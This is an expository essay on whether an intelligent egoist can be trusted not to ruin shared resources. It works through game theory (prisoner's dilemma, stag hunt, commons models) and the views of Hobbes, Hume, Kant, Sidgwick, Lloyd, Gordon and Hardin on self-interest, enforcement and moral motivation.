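# Self-interest, collective catastrophe and moral intelligence

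## The question and its terms

People who share a fishery, a pasture or a lake can ruin it even though none of them wants it ruined. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long asked what sometimes stops them. One answer is that intelligence does, because people who look far enough ahead will see that ruin is bad for everyone, themselves included. Another is that morality does, because people care about others or think it wrong to take more than their share.

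This raises two linked questions. If an agent reasons well but cares only for itself, can others rely on it not to help ruin what everyone depends on? And is the capacity for moral judgement a separate kind of intelligence, a part of general intelligence, or a matter of motive rather than intelligence?

If the clever egoist would always hold back, then good reasoning and ordinary self-concern would be enough to protect the lake without moral judgement. If she would sometimes help ruin it, fully understanding what she was doing, then people who hold back in her position have something she lacks. Her failure alone does not show whether that is an ability or a desire, since she may fail to see something that others see, or she may see it and not care.

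### Reasoning, selfishness and utility

The word "rational" often covers several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In Way's example from *Instrumental Rationality*, if you decide to give up smoking, it is rational to stop buying cigarettes. The definition does not assess the ends themselves. The encyclopedia gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button is the way to do it. He is perfectly coherent in deciding to press the button, but whether he *ought* to press it is a separate question. Philosophers who derive reasons from desires seem bound to say that he ought to, while those who derive reasons from what is valuable can deny it.

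Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe practical reason, a broader concept than instrumental rationality, as the general human capacity to settle by reflection what to do. If that capacity consists only of instrumental rationality, a person makes no mistake of reason in ignoring morality when it does not serve their ends. The orthogonality thesis generalizes the madman's case to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

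A self-interested agent, or egoist, gives weight only to her own welfare. Other people matter to her only as means or obstacles. An argument can include an egoist without assuming that real people are like her. Psychological egoism is the view that they are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes it from ethical egoism (one morally ought to do whatever maximises one's own interest) and rational egoism (the same claim about what one has reason to do). The evidence for psychological egoism is poor. In a series of experiments, Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested selfish explanations, one at a time, for why people who feel empathy help. Giving these people an easy way to escape the unpleasant sight did not reduce their helping, and neither did letting them believe that nobody would know whether they had helped.

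Some defenders of the view count the satisfaction of any desire as self-interest. By that definition, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is as selfish as one who pushes somebody else onto it, because both do what they most want to do. Welfare has to mean something narrower than getting whatever one wants, or the word "egoist" can't distinguish some people from others.

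The term "utility" causes most of the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes with respect to their preferences, or utilities, including outcomes that none of them intended. A utility figure records how an agent ranks outcomes, not why. Someone who wants above all to relieve famine and gives away her savings to do so is maximising her utility. A utility maximiser may therefore be an altruist, and an egoist may choose too foolishly to maximise utility.

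A self-centred agent may also neglect her own future. Someone whose desires are all selfish, but none of them about her old age, may skip her pension contributions. According to rational egoism, this is irrational, because the timing of a benefit does not matter in itself. This report considers a more capable agent, who reasons well and cares about her later life.

### A single prisoner's dilemma

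The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told an audience of psychologists. Two prisoners in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a second story with the same structure, in which the numbers are easier to see. Rose has a red cap, Bill has a blue one, and each would prefer the other's color. Each must choose whether to give the cap away or keep it, without a binding agreement. Each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. In the table, Rose's payoff comes first.

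| | Bill gives (cooperates) | Bill keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose keeps (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill gives, Rose gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Bill keeps, she gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better by 1 whatever Bill does, so it is called the dominant choice. The same holds for Bill, so both keep and get 1 each. If both had given, they would have got 2 each.

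An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, because in every other cell at least one player would gain by switching from giving to keeping.

Rose needs to know only her own payoffs to reach her conclusion. She does not have to predict what Bill will do or think ill of him. Greater intelligence would not help her, because although she would see that both would be better off exchanging, she would also see that giving up her cap does not cause Bill to give up his.

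Some philosophers dispute this last step when the players are alike. If Bill is an exact replica of Rose, the two will choose the same thing, so she should cooperate and get 2 rather than defect and get 1. The reasoning extends to imperfect copies. Let *q* be the probability that Bill does whatever Rose does. Her expected payoff is 2*q* if she cooperates and 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*, if she defects, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 3/4. The standard reply is that her choice is evidence about Bill's but has no effect on it, so she gains 1 by defecting whatever he does. Philosophers remain divided. Even if the argument is sound, it would help only egoists who face close copies of themselves.

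Concern for the other player changes the game much more directly. In this table, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If Rose counts each unit of Bill's welfare as worth *w* units of her own, giving is her best choice whenever 2*w* is greater than 1, even if Bill keeps. She therefore needs to care about his welfare only a little more than half as much as her own.

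That result depends on reading the numbers as welfare. Welfare and utility coincide for an egoist but not for an altruist, and if the *utilities* of two altruists formed a table like this one, the dominance argument would apply to them as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all have less success than if they had not pursued them rationally. Two campaigners, each devoted to one cause and indifferent to the other's, can face the same dilemma as two thieves. Unselfishness resolves it only when each player cares about what the other stands to lose.

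### From two players to a commons

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that many people can use, but whatever one person takes is lost to the rest. Fish are the usual example. A collective catastrophe is a large, lasting loss that falls on everyone in a group and is caused by its members' combined actions. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the link between the two famous in 1968 with a story of herdsmen on an open pasture. The reasoning resembles Rose's, with more players. Each user keeps the whole gain from taking more but bears only a small part of the damage. In *Rational choice theory*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (1998) says of group efforts in general that if everyone rationally tries to ride free on the others, the group fails and nobody benefits.

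Restraint on a commons, such as a shared pasture, means keeping total grazing within what the grass can stand. It does not mean ending grazing altogether, since the pasture would then feed nobody.

Dilemmas involving many people raise a difficulty that two-player dilemmas do not. One more can of rubbish in a lake makes no perceptible difference to the water. An egoist will tip it in if that is convenient, and a kind person may do the same if she considers only the effects of her own can. One response is universalisation, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did it. This question makes her consider the combined harm of everyone's cans, which she misses when she considers each can separately.

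Some shared problems, called coordination games, are easier because restraint is each player's best choice if enough others show restraint too. In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. An egoist will hunt stag if she thinks the chance that her partner will join her is above 3/4, since at 3/4 her expected payoff is 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as for hare. She needs enough confidence in her partner, but she doesn't need a moral motive.

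People may lack that confidence, though. Suppose a single polluter would spoil a lake with ten residents, and each resident thinks every other is as likely to pollute as not. Each would then put the chance that all nine others hold back at 1 in 512. Much of the disagreement about clever egoists is about whether a given resource is more like the stag hunt or the caps.

It also depends on time. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts relative to the same payoff now. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a loss of 100 next year counts as much as a loss of 90 today, and a loss of 100 in twenty years counts as much as a loss of about 12 today. The factor can represent impatience or the chance that the interaction will end, and John Nash noted in the early 1950s that the two are mathematically equivalent. A strict rational egoist cannot justify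 discounting by impatience, since the timing of a payoff does not matter to her in itself. She can still discount for the chance that she will not be alive by then, and she gives no weight to a collapse that comes after her death and does her no harm before it.

### Moral ability and moral motive

Judging that it would be wrong to take another netful seems to be different from being moved to leave the fish in the water. Moral motivation means being moved to act by others' welfare or by what is right, apart from any gain to oneself. Moral intelligence is the proposed ability to notice, judge and reason well about moral matters. Some definitions also include acting on the judgement, and under these a person who judges well but behaves badly has low rather than high moral intelligence. Psychologists who try to place this ability within a theory of intelligence usually start from the general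 factor, which underlies the positive correlations among mental test scores, or from Howard Gardner's rival theory of several intelligences.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it. Their test case, discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), is the amoralist, a clear-headed, strong-willed person who makes moral judgements and remains indifferent to them. Motivational internalists think there could be no such person. As Bromwich (2013) formulates their view, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Internalists say that apparent exceptions are insincere, have not grasped the concepts, or use "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Externalists reply that amoralists are easy to imagine. They think judgement and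 motive are linked, but only contingently, through widespread desires such as sympathy or the wish to be moral.

A strong enough version of internalism would settle the question about trust, because moral understanding would guarantee good conduct. On J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato thought philosopher-kings deserve unchecked power because knowing the good is enough to make them pursue it, even against contrary inclinations. Contemporary philosophers, including internalists, reject this view. They allow that competing desires can outweigh a moral motive and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. So even if internalism is true, sound judgement guarantees only some motive to spare the fish, which may not be enough.

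The philosopher Adina Roskies looked for amoralists among patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. These patients do normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral judgements agree with other people's. But they do not reliably act on those judgements, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies took as a sign that motivation was absent. Her critics reply that the patients no longer have moral concepts, that they are merely reporting what others call wrong, or that they do feel some motivation. The first two replies are hard to test, because critics who make them tend to treat the lack of motivation as proof that the judgement was not genuine.

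Research on psychopathic traits once seemed to show the same split between choice and judgment. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues reported in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) that people with high levels of these traits differ from others in what they choose in moral dilemmas, but not in what they judge to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes psychopathy as associated with choosing the course that produces the best total outcome, but not with judging that course right.

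Other results make the split less clear. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts an influential study in which psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder had trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests that many experiments miss such a deficit because standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect the judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies that measure sensitivity to consequences and sensitivity to moral norms separately, reports that psychopathy is associated with weaker sensitivity to norms in judgements as well as in decisions. That link has held up across many samples, so it is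 stronger evidence than the single experiment by Tassy and colleagues. A lack of concern probably weakens some kinds of moral perception and leaves others intact. Ability and motive are still distinct, but a person who lacks the motive may also lack part of the ability.

### What trust demands

An egoist has good reasons to behave well much of the time. She needs other people's cooperation, and if she breaks promises whenever it suits her, they will stop accepting her promises and may attack her. She does best by acting as if other people's interests mattered, provided they do the same for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism presents this argument and identifies two limits. The argument depends on the other party's power to reward or retaliate, so it gives her no reason to save a drowning stranger who can do neither. In a commons, the extreme case is people not yet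 born, who have no such power. The argument also cannot justify a sacrifice so large that no later benefit could make up for it.

According to the entry, she probably doesn't need to come to care about others to get the benefits of cooperation. Acting as if she cares for long enough will usually do, since other people often cannot see her motives and may have no interest in them.

An agent can therefore be trusted with a shared resource only if her restraint holds when nobody is watching, when those who would suffer cannot retaliate, and when the gain from defecting is unusually large. It also has to hold nearly every time. An agent who holds back on 99 occasions in 100, each independent of the others, has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them without a lapse, and one lapse may be enough to destroy a fish stock. People with moral motives have to meet the same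 standard, since they can also empty a fishery if they get the arithmetic wrong.

Enforcement can make an egoist behave, but her restraint lasts only while the expected penalty exceeds her gain. If keeping one's cap carries a fine of 4 and inspectors catch 30 per cent of keepers, Rose expects to lose 1.2 by keeping hers, more than the 1 she gains, so she gives. If they catch only 20 per cent, she expects to lose 0.8 and keeps her cap, though her mind and character have not changed.

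## Hobbes, Hume, Kant and Sidgwick on the clever egoist (1651–1907)

Fines deter an egoist only if inspectors catch enough offenders. Between 1651 and 1907, Hobbes, Hume, Kant and Sidgwick asked whether an egoist has any reason to restrain herself when enforcement is too weak to deter her. All four imagined people who understand what promises and laws are for, and who want to know why they should keep a promise or obey a law when breaking it would benefit them.

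### Hobbes and the Fool

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English Civil War. He thought that life without government is a war of everyone against everyone, and that people escape it by making agreements, which he calls covenants, and keeping them. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the book's fifteenth chapter, he gives the case against keeping them to a character he calls the Fool. The Fool accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. He denies only that injustice is always unreasonable:

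1. It is reasonable for each person to do whatever best serves his own preservation and contentment.
2. Breaking a covenant sometimes serves these better than keeping it, above all when the prize would make a man strong enough to ignore other people's power as well as their blame.
3. So it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant.

Hobbes illustrates this with an heir who kills his father to get the throne. He cites a rule of English law that the crown would still pass to an heir convicted of treason, and that the conviction would lapse at that moment.

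Before answering, Hobbes limits the question to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can compel performance. If two people exchange promises and neither has any assurance that the other will perform, he does not count the promises as covenants. The exchange of caps would be a case of the first kind if Bill had sent Rose the blue cap and she had yet to send him the red one.

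His reply runs as follows:

1. An act that foreseeably tends to a person's destruction is unreasonable, even if an accident turns it to his benefit.
2. Where there is no common power, nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everybody needs allies.
3. Someone who breaks a covenant thereby declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable, and no group that understood this would take him in or keep him.
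4. He is therefore safe only as long as other people are mistaken about him, and he cannot reasonably count on their mistakes.
5. So it is unreasonable to break a covenant.

The first premise is sound. Someone who stakes his house on a lottery ticket has chosen badly even if he wins. The first problem is with the third, because someone who breaks an agreement in secret declares nothing to anybody. Hobbes can still say that the secret may come out, but then the force of the threat of expulsion, like that of a fine, depends on how likely discovery is. Even if Rose would lose 200 by being expelled, cheating for a gain of 1 leaves her better off on average when the chance of discovery is 1 in 1,000. Hobbes has a stronger case in the war of all against all, where outcasts die, than in an ordinary country, where they can move to the next town.

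Hobbes's reply also assumes that the cheat will need allies later. A man who is dying or leaving for good may not need them, and nor may a usurper once he has the throne. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect a rebellion to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to do the same to him. These are good reasons to stay out of most coups, but they are predictions, and someone with strong evidence that he could take power and keep it could reasonably set them aside. In the twentieth century David Gauthier revived Hobbes's reply and tried to improve it.

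Hobbes did not expect the argument alone to keep the peace. He says in the same chapter that there is no justice or injustice until a coercive power exists whose punishments outweigh what people expect to gain by a breach. Chapter 17 of *Leviathan* describes this as a visible power that makes people keep their covenants through fear. Such a sovereign threatens to punish Rose if she keeps both caps, which also gives Bill the assurance he needs to send his first. Hobbes thought this assurance essential because, he says, the laws of nature always oblige us to want peace but oblige us to act on that wish only when others will do the same. A person who kept his promises where nobody else did would make himself their prey. With a sovereign in place, the exchange becomes more like the stag hunt. But fear of punishment does not deter someone who is certain that nobody will find out.

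*Of Other Laws of Nature* also bears on whether the egoist lacks an ability or a motive. According to Hobbes, a man who avoids injustice only out of fear is still unjust, because apparent benefit shapes his will. A just man scorns to owe his comfort to fraud, and Hobbes calls this nobleness of character rare. But he thinks even the least intelligent people can work out what justice requires, by judging their own actions as if they were someone else's, and other people's as if they were their own, so that self-love doesn't affect the judgment. If he is right, moral knowledge requires very little intelligence, and most people are short of motive rather than ability.

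### Hume's sensible knave

A century later David Hume described a more careful offender than the Fool, one who never announces what he thinks. He appears in the *Conclusion* of Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), near the end of an argument that virtue makes people happy. Hume says that temperance protects our health, good manners make us welcome, and kindness is pleasant to feel and remember. He sees one possible exception, justice, by which he chiefly means respecting property and keeping promises.

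Hume's wider theory explains why justice is vulnerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that he classes justice among the artificial virtues, which depend on human conventions. A kind act usually does some good by itself, but returning a rich man's purse does good mainly by supporting the institution of property, which will survive if one finder keeps one purse.

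Hume's sensible knave grants that no society could last without respect for property. But because human affairs are imperfectly run, he thinks a particular theft or broken promise may add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much damage. He concludes that the wisest man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

In a shared fishery, the knave would report his catch honestly when someone might check it and falsify his logbook when nobody could. As with the cans of rubbish in the lake, his claim about the damage is true of one false logbook but not of a whole fleet's. Noticing the collective result would give none of the knaves a selfish reason to stop.

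Hume concedes that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He says that a man whose heart does not rebel at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and that we should expect him to behave accordingly, but he does not accuse the man of a mistake in logic.

Hume instead mostly addresses people who are not knaves. He says they dislike treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and cannot be happy without peace of mind and a satisfactory view of their own conduct. This explains why an honest person stays honest, but the knave can cheat without losing any peace of mind. Hume adds that knaves who intend to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to meet a temptation they cannot resist and lose their reputation for good. This warning has less force against a knave with more self-control.

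Hume then claims, more boldly, that even the knaves who are never caught are the greatest dupes. They have given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost nothing. If so, the knave is wrong about his own welfare, which should matter to an egoist. But Hume assumes that the knave cheats for luxuries, when he might be cheating to pay for an operation that will save his life. It is also unclear what enjoyment he loses if he never took any pleasure in having a good character. In *Hume's Ethics* (2023), Peter Millican calls it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer. Hume probably doesn't have one for a knave with steady nerves and no conscience.

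The knave may nonetheless be a good judge of right and wrong. On Hume's account, a man who calls someone his enemy speaks from his own position, but a man who calls someone vicious takes up a point of view he shares with everybody else, and expresses a concern for humanity that everyone has to some degree. Hume asks us to grant only that people have enough benevolence to prefer what is useful to mankind when everything else is equal, though perhaps too little to move a finger. That may be enough to tell virtue from vice, but it would not protect a commons. If Rose had only this much benevolence, she could see clearly that keeping both caps was wrong and still keep them, because everything else is not equal in the exchange and her concern for Bill would be too faint to make her give hers up.

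### Kant's people of devils

Immanuel Kant did not try to persuade the knave. He asked whether a state could be made to work even if every citizen were like him. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he takes up the objection that a republic would need a nation of angels, because selfish men could never sustain one. His answer, in the supplement called *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, is that the problem of setting up a state has a solution "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". The argument can be set out like this:

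1. Rational beings need universal laws if they are to survive.
2. Each of them is secretly inclined to exempt himself from those laws.
3. A constitution can set their selfish inclinations against one another so that each holds the others in check.
4. Their public conduct will then be the same as if they had no such inclinations.
5. So people can establish a working state without first becoming morally better.

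The second premise describes Hume's knave fairly well. The devils have to be intelligent to see that they need the laws and to foresee what will happen to them if they break one.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Kant supports only weakly. He says the problem must be solvable because it requires only knowledge of how human inclinations work. He also observes that existing states, though badly organised, already come close in their outward behaviour to what right requires, and that morality is not the cause.

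Even if Kant is right, his claim covers only outward conduct under enforced laws. He acknowledges this when he says that the constitution forces a man to be a good citizen even if he is not morally good. He thinks that good morals may follow from a good constitution but should not be expected to produce one. A devil who is sure that nobody is watching still has his secret inclination and has no reason to resist it.

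The police, judges and inspectors in this state are devils too. Harrison (2001), in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, describes the same difficulty in the work of Kant's contemporary Jeremy Bentham, who wanted laws that would lead self-interested people to serve the general happiness. Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, whose layout was meant to keep the prisoners in order, and then had to work out what would keep its governor in order. He also had to explain why a legislator would want to pass good laws, and why he was giving such apparently unselfish advice. Later in life he settled on democracy. If everyone pursues their own happiness and the majority governs, the majority will aim at its own happiness. That may deal with selfish rulers, but it offers much less to people outside the majority, and nothing to those not yet born.

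Paying selfish people to enforce rules honestly is harder than it looks. Suppose the fine for keeping one's cap is 4. An offender will pay a bribe of up to 4 to escape it, and a selfish inspector will accept. The state could offer inspectors a reward of 5 for each offence they report, which is more than any offender would pay. But then an inspector and a friend can stage an offence, pay the fine of 4, collect the reward of 5 and share the difference. Further checks might stop this too. Kant may be right that some arrangement would work well enough, but he does not describe one. Experiments in the last few decades have tested how well sanctions work on real groups.

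Someone also has to found the state. Every devil would gain from it, but each would rather leave the labour and danger to the others. Kant answers that neighbouring peoples press on one another, and the threat of war forces each people to form a state for its own defence. This gives the devils as a group an excellent reason to act, but it does not explain why any one of them would do his share.

No one can enforce rules between states. Kant says that independent neighbours are in a state of war unless a federation prevents it, but he also opposes a single world government. He thinks laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and he expects a universal monarchy to become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He puts his hope in trade, which he considers incompatible with war. States need money, so they have to keep the peace whether or not they have a moral wish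 to. Kant thinks this makes peace realistic enough that working for it is a duty, but he does not claim that anyone can predict peace on this basis.

Trade would do little to protect a fish stock that moves between two countries' waters. It gives each country a reason not to attack the other's harbours, but also a reason to catch more fish to sell.

### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick examined the egoist's position more patiently than any of his predecessors. He first published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and revised it until his death in 1900. The seventh edition (1907) reprints his last version. He wanted to know whether someone who aimed only at her own greatest happiness would always find it prudent to do her duty. To find out, he examined the "sanctions" of morality, Bentham's word for the pleasures and pains that motivate people to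 obey its rules.

Sidgwick says that even in the most orderly societies, the law does not make every secret crime foolish, because the risk of discovery is sometimes so small that an almost certain gain outweighs it. He partly agrees with Kant, in that he thinks a society made up entirely of rational egoists would tend to stay orderly once they had organised it, because they would see how much they all stood to lose by a revolution. But real societies are not made up entirely of rational egoists, and the disorder that other people cause may give a cool and skilful egoist wealth and power that she could never have had in peacetime.

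Like the law, the desire for other people's good opinion doesn't deter crimes that can be kept secret. Sidgwick adds that an egoist only has to appear useful to win that good opinion. The desire for it gives an egoist good reason to be considerate to the rich and powerful, but very little reason to consider the poor and feeble, who can't retaliate. And people seldom punish conduct that injures nobody in particular, even if it lowers the general happiness in the long run. Sidgwick is thinking of sensuality and luxury, but the same is true of overfishing. He also notices that trades and professions develop laxer codes of their own, and that a member who keeps to the stricter rule may come to seem eccentric. If every skipper in a harbour falsified his logbook, a newcomer could do the same without losing the others' good opinion.

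That leaves conscience, which Hume mainly relied on. Sidgwick tests it on a soldier whose duty is to face a certain and painful death. Doing his duty would be in the soldier's interest only if remorse at having run away would make the rest of his life worthless. Sidgwick thinks it extravagant to believe that most people would feel such remorse.

An egoist might try to avoid the problem by training herself to love virtue so much that she stopped calculating. Sidgwick thinks this would only partly work, because while she still believes that her own interest is the ultimate end, she can always reconsider when virtue demands an extreme sacrifice, whatever habits she has formed. Others therefore can't be sure of her when they most need to rely on her. Sidgwick allows that she might be happier if she gave up egoism and devoted herself to duty, but he doubts that this is true of most people.

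Sympathy does not make duty and self-interest coincide either. Sidgwick rates its pleasures highly and thinks most people would be happier with more of it. But strong sympathy extends only to a few people, so it can make a parent more willing to sacrifice strangers for a child. It also offers little reward to someone working alone for results she will never see, as people who protect a resource for later generations often do.

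Having found no sanction that always makes duty prudent, Sidgwick turns to what reason itself requires. His argument, put together from sections 1 and 5 of the concluding chapter, is this:

1. It is reasonable for me to do what I believe will best promote the happiness of everyone. Sidgwick finds this as certain as any axiom of arithmetic.
2. It is also reasonable for me to refuse to sacrifice my own happiness to any other end. The distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, and I am concerned with my own life in a way that I am not concerned with anybody else's.
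3. Experience does not show that these two aims always call for the same act.
4. Reflection on morality gives no assurance that God, or the order of the world, makes them coincide.
5. So, as far as we can tell, there may be cases in which it is reasonable to do one's duty and equally reasonable not to.

He called this the dualism of practical reason. When the two aims agree, as they usually do, reason firmly supports doing one's duty. When they conflict, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side", and the outcome has to depend on which of the person's non-rational impulses is stronger.

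Sidgwick also explains why universalisation would not move the egoist. In a note on his own development, which his editor printed in the preface, he imagines an egoist schooled in Hobbes who accepts Kant's principle that what is right for me must be right for everyone in similar circumstances. This egoist readily agrees that everyone else should put their own happiness first. As a spectator he would like other people to sacrifice themselves for the general good, but he does not expect them to, and he would not do it himself. His position is consistent, and Sidgwick could find no effective way to refute it.

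The second premise is easier to criticise. *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (Andes, 2019) discusses a reply by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They argue that natural selection would have led us to think it reasonable to favour ourselves whether or not it is, so how obvious this seems is poor evidence that it is true. Concern for everyone's good is harder to explain in this way. If they are right, the egoist is mistaken about what she has reason to do, though she might accept this and still not care about anyone else.

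Sidgwick knew that a God who rewarded duty would remove the conflict between duty and self-interest, but he did not think the wish for a tidy ethics was evidence that such a God existed. He also spent much of his life investigating psychic phenomena. *Sidgwick, Origen, and the Reconciliation of Egoism and Morality* closely connects this interest with the dualism. If people survive death, doing their duty might eventually serve their self-interest.

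The conclusion troubled Sidgwick. Harrison recounts that he ended the first edition by declaring that, without a solution, the "Cosmos of Duty" is reduced to a chaos and the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail. He cut that ending from the second edition. In the final version he says only that we would have to give up the idea of making morality completely rational, and that this would not be a reason to give up morality.

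Sidgwick gives reason a larger role in moral knowledge than Hume does. He thinks we grasp by reason that other people's happiness matters as much as our own, and Harrison points out that he was an internalist about moral motivation. But he suspected that in many people the impulse to act on such judgements is feeble. So on his account, someone could see the moral truth clearly, reason without error, and still put herself first.

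Hobbes, Hume, Kant and Sidgwick broadly agreed that self-interest supports order where other people detect and punish breaches. Sidgwick thought that, without a change in people's feelings, interest and duty would coincide completely only in a Utopia where the law matched moral opinion, people agreed about morals as they do about mathematics, and every offence was discovered and duly punished. The four disagreed about the breach that nobody detects. Hobbes thought it unreasonable because no one can count on escaping detection. Hume thought decent people would not want to commit it, and Kant designed his constitution to govern only what people do in public. Sidgwick thought an egoist who committed it might be acting as reasonably as someone who refused.

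## Shared resources and repeated dealings (1833–1993)

Hume's knave thought that one dishonest act would do society very little damage. In 1833 William Forster Lloyd, lecturing on population at Oxford, showed how an honest farmer could reason similarly about grazing. EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* quotes the main passage. A man who puts extra cattle into his own field when it has no grass to spare gains nothing, because they eat what his other cattle would have eaten. If he puts them on a common, they eat grass that everybody's cattle would have eaten, so his own lose only a small part of it.

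Suppose ten herdsmen with equal herds share a pasture. An extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but lowers the total value of the herds by 3. (The figures in this and later worked examples are illustrations and do not come from the works discussed.) The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.3, so he gains 0.7, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 3. They are in the same position as Rose and Bill with their caps, because adding a cow is the dominant choice for each herdsman but leaves all of them worse off when everyone does it.

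Suppose *n* herdsmen share a pasture and bear any damage to it equally, and each extra cow is worth 1 to its owner. A selfish herdsman adds a cow whenever the total damage it does is less than *n*, although the group loses whenever the damage is more than 1. So the more people share a pasture, the more damage each is willing to do to it. He stops when his share of the damage would exceed his gain. With ten herdsmen, for example, if another cow would do damage of 12, his share would be 1.2, and he would not add it.

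### Gordon's fishery

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, the economist H. Scott Gordon (1954) traced most of what people call overexploitation of fisheries to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Economic rent is the surplus left after fishers have covered their costs, including a normal return on their boats and labour. With no owner to limit access and keep this surplus, new boats arrive until it is gone.

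In a hypothetical fishery, a boat costs 20 a season to run, and each boat's catch is worth 100 minus 10 for every boat fishing. With four boats, each catch is worth 60 and each boat makes a profit of 40. Their total profit of 160 is the most this fishery can produce. A fifth skipper expects a catch worth 50 and a profit of 30, so he joins, ignoring the 10 that his arrival costs each of the other four. Boats keep joining until there are eight, each with a catch worth 20 and no profit. The total catch is then worth 160, down from 240 with four boats.

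Colin Clark (2013), a mathematician who studied fishery economics, calls this economics "upside down". Higher prices or lower costs normally lead an industry to increase its productive capacity, but here they reduce it. If the cost of a boat fell from 20 to 10, a ninth skipper would join, and the nine boats would land only 90 in total.

In Gordon's model, fishing stops being profitable before the fish run out. Fishers then stop arriving, and if the last few fish are expensive to find, some will survive. The fish lose this protection if equipment becomes cheap enough, or if rarity drives up their price.

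### Hardin on conscience and coercion

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) gave Lloyd's story its famous name. After adding one animal, Hardin's herdsman repeats Lloyd's calculation and adds another. Hardin concludes that every herdsman is locked into increasing his herd without limit, and that freedom in a commons ruins them all. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that the argument was not new and that Hardin does not mention Gordon.

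The arithmetic doesn't prove that the pasture will be damaged past recovery. A herdsman who calculates correctly stops adding animals when his share of the damage from another would exceed his gain. The pasture may be badly damaged by then, but whether it can recover depends on how many people use it and how well the grass regrows.

Hardin's main subject was population growth. He argued that overpopulation has no technical solution, which he defined as one that needs new techniques from the natural sciences but little or no change in people's values. The essay's subtitle, quoted in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019), adds that the problem "requires a fundamental extension in morality".

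As part of this extension, Hardin claims that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system when someone performs it. In the early nineteenth century a plainsman could kill a bison, cut out the tongue for his dinner and leave the rest without being wasteful in any important sense. With only a few thousand bison left, the same act would appal us. Hardin thinks traditional commandments are poor guides in a crowded world because they make no allowance for circumstances.

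If he is right, good intentions and a list of rules are not enough for moral judgement. The plainsman also has to know roughly how many bison are left. An egoist could know this too, but it would give her no reason to spare the animal unless she wanted bison later.

Hardin might then have been expected to ask people for more conscience, but he rejects such appeals, and his main objection comes from Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist:

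1. People differ in how strongly they respond to a plea to have fewer children.
2. Those who respond least have the most children.
3. Children tend to take after their parents, through inheritance or upbringing.
4. So each generation contains a smaller proportion of people who respond.

If conscientious couples had two children and the rest had three, and every child took after its parents, the conscientious would fall from half the population to under 2 per cent in ten generations. Darwin himself thought the change might take hundreds of generations. Children often live differently from their parents, which would slow the change further or stop it.

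Hardin says the argument applies equally well to any commons, but he doesn't show this. A herdsman who holds back has fewer cattle than his neighbours, but that doesn't mean he has fewer children or that fewer people copy him. If the neighbours admire him or punish those who don't hold back, more people may copy him.

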